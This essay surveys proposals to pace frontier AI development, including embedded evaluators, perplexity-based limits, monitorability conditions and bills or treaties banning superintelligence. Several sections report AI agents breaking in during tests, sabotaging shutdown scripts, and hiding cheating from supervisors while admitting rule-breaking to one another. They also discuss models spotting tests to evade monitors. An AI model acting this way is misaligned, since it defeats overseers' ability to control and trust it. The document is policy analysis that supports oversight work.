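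His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

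OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's call for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes as backing the argument without outlining any policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about either of Amodei's worries, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and AI speeds up AI research inside the companies whether or not the public can use it.

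President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. His opposition matters because Amodei expects some of the coordination in his plan to need government support.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The rest of his plan depends on these evaluators because outsiders cannot observe the pace of AI development. A data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes, according to The New Indian Express.

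METR began this work at Anthropic in the autumn, and the redactions to its report already show one limit of the arrangement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but thinks neither has given them fully employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect. That reason is understandable, but it leaves the companies deciding what evaluators see, whereas a bank cannot choose which loans its supervisor examines.

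### What the companies paused

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. The Press Trust of India reported at the time that the pause also covered running those models with tools, which agents need to reach other computers. The pause did not cover OpenAI's less capable models or delay new products for long, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) mentions "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure.

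Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that the delay let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also held back some models and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

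| Step | What the company stopped or delayed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Its less capable models |
| Anthropic's delay to January | Pretraining of its next model | Work on models it had already pretrained |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to make later models more capable | Research on alignment, security and safety |
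| Anthropic's hold on releases | General release of some new frontier models | Products already on sale |

Only the wait is designed to last, out of these steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require a similar wait, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

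If developers must wait *w* days before using a new model to help build the next one, a chain in which every model helps build its successor can add at most 365/*w* models a year, however fast the models work. A wait of 14 days allows 26 models a year, 60 days allows six and 90 days allows four. Developers now take months over each generation, so a 14-day wait will barely slow them. It would start to matter if AI could build its successor in a week or two, which is the runaway process that Amodei wants to prevent. The 60- and 90-day waits would matter much sooner.

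The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that these measures have much effect. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, ten days before its shares began trading.

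Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts that point. But thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic warned investors in the same prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". His September essay therefore did not commit the company to any timing. An embedded evaluator could settle such doubts by confirming when training stopped and started, if the company let the evaluator publish the dates.

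### How perplexity works

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure that companies could use to set a common limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the higher the probability it gives to the actual next token, the better its score.

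For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position *i*:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is also how Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* computes it. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average is 0.83, most of which comes from the last token. The perplexity is exp(0.83), or about 2.3, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens.

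OpenAI published the average without taking its exponential. Engineers call this number log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. The table converts OpenAI's approximate figures, assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention in machine learning. The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
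|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Models with transformative skills in hacking and mathematics | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

If OpenAI had used base-2 logarithms, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 instead of 2.69, but the models would come in the same order.

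The dataset matters more than the base. OpenAI measured how well its models predict its own internal code, using a fixed snapshot that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is repetitive, so it is much easier to predict than most prose. The Hugging Face documentation gives GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, a perplexity of 19.44 on a different text. Comparing that with GPT-3.5's 2.69 would greatly exaggerate the improvement. Pachocki also warns that code is a poor test of the earliest models because of what OpenAI trained them on.

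### What a limit on perplexity would mean

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone goes past it. Further limits would follow. If they set the first at 0.70 on OpenAI's dataset, a company would test its model at intervals during pretraining and stop when the score fell to 0.70. It could still fine-tune the model and build products on it, but could not pretrain a better one until it met the agreed condition.

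OpenAI already has a model at 0.76, only 0.06 below that limit. This gap is smaller than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Pachocki prefers this measure to ordinary tests because new abilities have appeared as perplexity fell, while tests have become useless within a few years, and giving GPT-2 a modern exam would reveal little. He also worries about a feedback loop in which better models find better ways to pretrain models, leading to still better models. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, comparable to its recent results in mathematics, and he doubts that it will improve safety research as quickly. OpenAI attributes most of its speed-up in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

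Perplexity also reflects gains from better training methods, which the compute thresholds in the American state laws and the EU's AI Act do not capture. thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity much better than compute for this reason but is unsure it is the right measure for pacing development.

### Why monitorability comes first

OpenAI thinks the condition for passing the first limit should focus on monitorability, which is how reliably people can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. It chose this condition because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Developers now rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to deteriorate further as perplexity falls,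 and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them. His one example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

The choice is sensible because Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear at 0.70, and he admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A test for skill with biological weapons would miss a danger nobody has thought of, but a developer that can see what its model is doing has some chance of noticing any kind of danger.

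Setting a pass mark for monitorability will be hard. Developers could, for example, secretly instruct a model to sabotage 1,000 tasks and require the monitor to catch 990 of them. But a model that recognises it is being tested may hide less, or hide differently, than it would in real work. The test would also use a model at the limit, while the decision concerns a stronger one that does not exist yet. A monitor that works at 0.70 might fail at 0.66, so a cautious standard would require developers to repeat the test at short intervals after they resume development.

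### A cap relative to people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Those limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

The cap differs from a safety test because a company could solve alignment and still have to stop. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A government advised by such a system could accept or reject its plans but could not judge them, and would probably end up accepting nearly all of them. People who think alignment is the whole problem will find the cap needlessly strict, because holding back an aligned system delays cures for diseases. Supporters of the cap can reply that people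 would have to take the system's alignment on trust, because they could no longer follow its reasoning well enough to check.

OpenAI has become more cautious in the past year. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and raised the possibility of the whole field slowing down to study them. The company now says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

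The cap still has no unit of measurement. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but the scale has no human score, and a person's skill at guessing the next token in a computer program would be a poor measure of their intelligence. OpenAI leaves the cap's level to society but doesn't propose how society would decide it. Altman called the cap a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

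### Comparing scores between companies

A shared limit requires comparable scores. Raw perplexity is calculated from a model's average loss per token, so it isn't comparable between companies that use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models process the same file. One splits it into 100 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80, and the other splits it into 125 tokens and has an average loss of 0.64. Both have a total loss of 80, so they predicted the file equally well, but a rule to stop development when average loss falls below 0.70 would apply only to the second.

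*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that correcting for tokenizers changed models' perplexity by anywhere from zero to more than 20%. A 20% increase in perplexity adds about 0.18 to log-perplexity, more than twice the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's own series may also be affected, since the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to thezvi.

Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, supported Pachocki's call for transparency. With OpenAI's permission, he published a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's tokenizer and dataset. For other companies, Suleyman suggested bits per byte, which divides the total by the file's length in bytes instead of the number of tokens. Both models in the example above would score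 0.29.

Measuring in bits per byte solves the tokenizer problem but not the problem of which dataset to test on. Rivals cannot test their models on OpenAI's private code without its permission, and if OpenAI published the code, a company could train on it and spoil the test. A company could also stay above the limit by training on less code, even if its model was becoming dangerously good at biology. A neutral body would probably have to hold a varied, secret collection of texts and run the tests itself.

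### Gains that perplexity misses

Perplexity measures only what a model learns in pretraining. Developers then train the model further, for example to reason step by step before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that this reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity.

The measure can miss most of the progress between models. thezvi points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress, including the first reasoning models. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so the measure is more informative now than it was in 2025, but later training could again become the main source of progress.

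Pachocki responds that pretraining creates a model's hard-to-predict abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. This may be true, but the public is exposed to the abilities that developers have drawn out. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and given the record from 2023 to 2025, those evaluations would have to count at least as much as perplexity.

It is also unclear where to put a limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Because everything about the models was improving at the same time, thezvi doubts that the fall in perplexity caused the jump in mathematical skill. No text is perfectly predictable, so scores will eventually flatten out near an unknown minimum, where Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence.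 If so, limits set at equal intervals would allow larger and larger leaps between checks.

### Whether rivals can make a pact

Pachocki gave no figure for the first limit and no date for agreeing on one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI presents it as the start of a discussion, which is fair for a first proposal, but a company can support a limit that has no number without giving anything up.

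Anthropic, the most important rival, has emphasised capability tests more than perplexity. thezvi urged it to publish its scores, but acknowledged that securities law restricts what it can disclose until 14 December because it has only just gone public. Google DeepMind has backed pacing since September. PYMNTS cites the company's researchers as saying that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, which is more a general point about the measure than an answer to Pachocki. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote in the same week that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. He called for urgent progress on safety but did not go as far as accepting a common limit. xAI's position is still based on Musk's remarks in September.

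AI companies that agree to shared limits might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A pact not to train better models looks a lot like such an agreement, and good motives may not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that the ban protected public safety. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and his plan includes an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express. A company can adopt a limit alone without this legal risk, but it then bears the disadvantage alone, which is what OpenAI complained about after its September pause. If a legislature set the limit, companies would not need a private agreement.

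Legislation would also address the objection that the companies are judging themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he asks why the public should let the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit near today's frontier could also protect the leaders, because they would keep their customers and data while they stopped improving their models. But it would give weaker companies time to catch up, so it is not obvious who would gain.

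Amodei's November essay contains a good answer to Karpf. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants a federal law that leaves states free to be stricter in most areas. Until such a law exists, the companies could make their own limits more credible by letting embedded evaluators measure the perplexity scores and publish them without needing the companies' approval.

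## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Campaigners for a prohibition want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and would lift the ban only under strict conditions, if ever. Bills in the United States and Britain would impose such a ban, as Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, would let its cap on superintelligence rise as safety techniques improve.

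### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It said the ban should last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted both conditions. The bill would have stopped the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law.

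Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, and more than 100,000 people eventually joined them. The signatories' politics varied widely, and they included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. Later essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, call for slower training, which falls well short of a ban. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy.

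Ball had a point about the conditions. The statement doesn't specify which scientists count, how many must agree or how anyone would measure public support. It may also be hard to reach a consensus that superintelligence is safe before anyone has built one. But engineers do this with other dangerous machines, such as nuclear reactors, which they must show to be safe by calculation and component tests before switching them on. Supporters of the statement can reply that if nobody can make a comparable case for superintelligence, that is a reason not to build it.

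### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would permanently ban superintelligence and place a temporary pause on other advanced AI. They announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, and introduced it on 23 September.

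The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the ban in two ways. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Only the first wording would ban a system that equals people at most intellectual work without surpassing them, so it would ban AGI as well as superintelligence.

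Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. A system that was good enough at hacking and manipulation could meet this test without being better than people at most things.

The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Under the bill, developers would have to stop work on these systems until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The EU uses the same threshold to impose reporting and safety duties, but it lets developers continue working.

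According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a developer would then submit a plan to the department before development and need final approval before public release. The department would monitor the system throughout its life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. If the system turned out to be a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction.

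A person who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action forcing a company to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business.

The pause has no end date, so its length would depend on how quickly the government could create a department and write rules. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by leaving the department without a secretary, or make it nearly meaningless by appointing one who approved everything. A deadline for the rules, with a fallback if the department missed it, would reduce the risk of a prolonged pause.

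### How present systems measure up

The bill also lists abilities that it treats as warning signs. Roll Call calls them "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and reports that the bill would ban systems that display them. Crowell & Moring instead describes several of them as part of the definition of superintelligence. This matters because companies have already built systems that show some of these abilities.

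| Listed ability | Evidence from present systems |
|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research | METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by 1.3 to 3 times, mostly because of AI |
| Entering secured systems without permission | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have done this during tests |
| Continuing to run when people try to shut it down | In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script |
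| Deceiving people | OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the attack on Hugging Face |
| Modifying its own functions | Agents can rewrite the notes and software tools they use, but this may not count |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | In February 2026 Anthropic could show neither that its models' risk of helping with biological weapons was high nor that it was low |

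Meta's case became public after the others. MeriTalk reports that one of Meta's models hacked another company when a testing error gave the model internet access. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, so the deception is hard to dismiss as an accident.

Read strictly, the list covers models that millions of people already use. Caleb Max, who leads the business-friendly National Artificial Intelligence Association, made this objection when the bill came out. He argued that it would amount to a ban on AI because some executives could say their companies had already crossed its threshold. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* reports that he also called the penalties ill-defined and probably unconstitutional. American courts can strike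 down a criminal law if it is too vague for an ordinary person to tell what it forbids, and a 20-year prison term would invite such a challenge.

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities supports his claim. A model that could break into secured systems might go back to its developer for repair. But developers don't yet know how to reliably remove a capability. They mostly train the model to refuse to use it, and users often find ways around the refusals. Hacking is also hard to separate from ordinary programming, because a model that can find and fix a security flaw usually knows enough to exploit it.

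The list would work better if it specified degrees. Almost any good coding assistant speeds up AI research a little, which matters much less than a model that made it ten times as fast. Someone would still have to measure the speedup, and METR's wide range shows that such measurements remain rough.

### Bans on recursive self-improvement

An adviser who helped draft the bill said it aims to prevent recursive self-improvement, according to TRT Haber. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar also stressed this aim to reporters. Lawmakers could ban this process, which many researchers expect to lead to superintelligence, without having to define how intelligent a system may become.

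Representative Ro Khanna of California, a cosponsor of the bill, plans a separate bill focused on recursive self-improvement. Crowell & Moring describe his Human Control Over AI Act as prohibiting models capable of it until a set of federal guardrails is in place. Company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards would face criminal penalties. Khanna would also create an offence of "crimes against humanity" for deploying a model that destroys civilian populations. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, has proposed banning both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, creating an independent safety agency, and requiring reports of breaches.

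The penalties for employees are the more useful part of Khanna's plan. They would give an engineer a strong personal reason to refuse if a manager wanted monitoring switched off to finish a test. The offence of destroying a civilian population could apply only after a disaster, and people who release a dangerous model usually don't expect one.

A ban on AI "capable of" improving itself could be hard to follow. People at Anthropic still direct the company's research, so its models do not improve themselves in the full sense. But the models might be capable of it if someone gave them enough computing power and let them run. A rule about what companies do, such as a limit on how much of their research they may hand over to AI, would be easier to follow than one about what a model could do in principle. Embedded evaluators could check such a limit. The waiting period that Amodei proposes would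 slow self-improvement without banning it.

### Aguirre's caps and tiers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published a fuller design in *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. Its eighth chapter, "How to not build AGI", separates developments that governments should prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from those they should manage. Aguirre argues that the prohibitions need precise definitions and practical enforcement, while general AI systems that already exist need strong institutions because they involve too many grey areas for such rules.

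One proposal would first require developers to measure and report, by a common standard, the computing power they use to train and run their models. Governments would then cap both, at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. Nearly every law so far has left out the computing power used to run a model, but a model that thinks a thousand times faster than a person may be impossible to supervise, even if training it took little compute.

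He would enforce the caps partly through the chips. Many phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved software and can lock out a thief, and AI chips could have similar features. A chip could work only in an approved location, or connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also run on a metered licence, stopping after a set number of operations unless a regulator renewed permission. The regulator would shut down a model by withholding the renewal.

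Aguirre proposes liability rules for systems below the caps. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so an injured person would not have to prove negligence. Executives could also be personally liable. Systems that lack one of these properties would face lighter rules. A developer of medical software could avoid the heaviest liability by keeping the software narrow, or by having it advise a doctor rather than act itself.

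The safety rules depend on the same three properties. A system weak in all of them would need no special permission. One strong in two would need registration and a safety case, a documented argument that its risks are acceptably low. One strong in all three would need a regulator's approval before training and again before release. Anything above the caps would be illegal until governments agreed internationally to raise the caps. These rules are stricter than any law in force, but they give companies a reason to build specialised tools, which Aguirre prefers to general agents.

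### The draft international agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, would set the limit much lower. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

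Members would first find and register their AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to move into a facility that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require members to declare and monitor those above 10^22. A lower limit would apply to further training of existing models, which matters because most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from such training.

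A cluster of 16 H100s, just small enough to escape registration, could hardly break the treaty's main limit of 10^24 operations on its own. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so 16 of them running at 40% of that rate would need about five years to reach the limit. Someone could still hide many small clusters and link them, so the treaty also provides for inspections.

Finally, members would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The ban would cover work on more efficient training methods, which most computer scientists now regard as ordinary research.

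The three proposals differ most in where they set the limit. The example model in the EU section, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data, would take 6 × 10^24 operations to train.

| Proposal | Limit on training | Could a developer train the example model? | What would let developers go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | 10^25 operations during the pause | Yes | The new department's rules and approval |
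| Aguirre | 10^27 operations | Yes, subject to the safety rules | An international agreement to raise the cap |
| MIRI researchers | 10^24 operations | No | Agreement that development can proceed without the dangers |

MIRI's researchers think their treaty would be strict enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they admit that the political will for it does not exist.

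### The case for a ban

Supporters of all these proposals argue that nobody can yet control a superintelligence. Companies have lost control of their agents during tests, and OpenAI itself reports that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A company can recover if one of today's agents escapes, but people might never regain control of a system far more capable than they are. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

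The argument has persuaded some people inside the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements do not show what most of their colleagues think.

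There is strong evidence that present models are hard to control. The claim that a superintelligence would be impossible to control is an extrapolation, because researchers cannot test it, but it is not unreasonable. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should not wait for another warning shot. Waiting for direct evidence is a bad policy if the world might not recover from the first serious failure.

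Sanders's office also argued in September that no major company had taken meaningful steps to match its promises to pause. That claim is less accurate now because OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some training, though each decides for itself when to resume.

### Whether anyone can draw the line

The ambiguities in the Sanders and Casar bill support the objection that no one can define superintelligence well enough to ban it. ControlAI, however, welcomed the bill's definition, which is based on the capacity to overpower the federal government, because it lets lawmakers target the danger without predicting how such a system would work.

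Defining superintelligence as a system that could overthrow a government describes well what people fear, but it is a poor test because the only conclusive proof would be an actual overthrow. Evaluators would have to infer the ability from weaker signs, such as hacking skill, and would still end up arguing about how much capability is too much.

Aguirre and MIRI's researchers have a better answer, which is to set the legal limit well short of superintelligence and base it on compute. This works like a speed limit. Nobody knows exactly how fast a given driver can go before becoming dangerous, but a limit of 50 kilometres an hour is easy to check. The drawback is that the rule will stop some harmless models and may miss a dangerous one as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations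 today would fit under MIRI's limit in a little over four years. MIRI's researchers therefore have to either keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, and their treaty allows for both.

### Countries that refuse or cheat

Casar acknowledges that people inside and outside the tech industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Aguirre accepts the premise of this objection, writing that developers can generally get around a local prohibition by moving elsewhere. A ban that only the United States obeyed would hold back the companies most willing to accept outside scrutiny while others caught up.

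The bill's sponsors answer that it would direct the government to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, and to use policies such as export controls in the meantime. These measures help most while the United States is ahead. Trump says it leads China "by a lot". If he is right, the United States would be unlikely to lose its lead by pausing for several months, but it might if the pause had no end date. The bill would be easier to defend if it tied the length of the pause to what other countries did.

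States that join a treaty might still cheat. Proponents point out that large AI models need scarce, expensive chips that only a few companies can make, which makes training harder to hide than software. However, it is uncertain how far states could verify each other's compliance, and chips already in use lack most of the features Aguirre describes.

### How intrusive enforcement would be

Enforcement would require the government to know who owns powerful chips and how they use them. MIRI's researchers would reduce the intrusion by exempting small clusters. Even 16 H100s cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the rules would rarely affect a person with a gaming computer. Inspectors could also check what kind of work a chip was doing without reading everyone's data, although the technology for this is immature.

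Limits on research are much harder to justify than limits on chips. A government can count chips, but to stop people from discovering better training methods it would have to watch what scientists study and sometimes prevent them from publishing. Supporters compare this with secrecy about nuclear weapons, which has itself been hard to keep. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but gave up after other publications printed similar material. Bomb designs also have few other uses, whereas a more efficient way to train AI might help a hospital as much as a weapons programme.

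Narayanan and Kapoor would reject such powers on principle, because reasonable people disagree about the danger. Proponents' best reply is that governments would need more intrusive powers if they waited. Superintelligence might later need far fewer chips, and governments would then have to control ordinary computers rather than a few large data centres. This reply depends on the early controls working. If people find methods that need fewer chips anyway, governments would end up wanting to control both data centres and ordinary computers.

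### The benefits people would lose

Daniel Castro, president of the technology policy think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called a ban a profound mistake. He argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF (2026)). If AI could bring a cure forward by five years, a ban would lead to deaths, though nobody could identify the people who died because of it.

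Casar is also excited about medical breakthroughs, and says the bill would still allow them. Current models would remain useful for years, and specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, need far less compute than frontier models. This partly answers Castro's objection. But the pause would cover general models above 10^25 operations whether or not they were dangerous, and some benefits may require such models.

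Critics who share the sponsors' worries have suggested less drastic measures. Kevin Frazier, an AI policy specialist at the University of Texas School of Law, praised the bill's urgency but thought it overlooked other ways to prevent harm, such as independent verification organisations like those in the FRONTIER Act. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, credited the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. Proponents would reply that a verifier can judge a model only if someone knows what would make it safe, and that nobody knows what would make a superintelligence safe.

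A ban on superintelligence would forgo the most benefit if researchers learned to control the technology and the law still forbade it. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow its ban to end once there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Sanders and Casar bill would make the ban permanent, so lifting it would take another act of Congress. Someone could therefore support the statement but oppose the bill.

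## International agreements and institutions for advanced AI

A law in one country cannot stop a developer in another, so campaigners for a ban want a treaty, as do many people who would accept milder rules. So far, states have mostly agreed to study the risks of AI and to continue discussions. Hardly anything they have signed binds the companies that build frontier models, and no government can yet reliably check what models are being trained in another country's data centres.

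### The Millennium Project's expert study

The Millennium Project, a think tank that links groups of futures researchers around the world, ran one of the few expert studies on governing AGI internationally. It first collected the views of 55 AGI experts on 22 questions. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute funded that phase, according to the think tank's *Future AI* (2026). The answers led to a larger survey, published as *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024).

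That survey was a Real-Time Delphi, open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. During that time, participants could revise their answers as often as they liked, and they could sign their comments. The MIT study of AI risks was also a Delphi, but it ran in fixed rounds.

Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. The Millennium Project's branches and contacts recruited them, and deliberately included diplomats, lawyers, politicians, futurists and ethicists as well as AI specialists. Like GovAI's survey, the study is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think.

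Respondents rated 41 possible requirements out of 10. The table gives the share who rated a requirement 9 or 10.

| Requirement | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable its off-switch or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| People can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules, and it can also shut down automatically | 70% |
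| A UN agency can address and deter AGI arms races | 66% |
| Developers must prove safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 57% |
| Authorised outsiders can make unscheduled inspections | 47% |
| The UN agency can examine an AGI's code at random | 40% |
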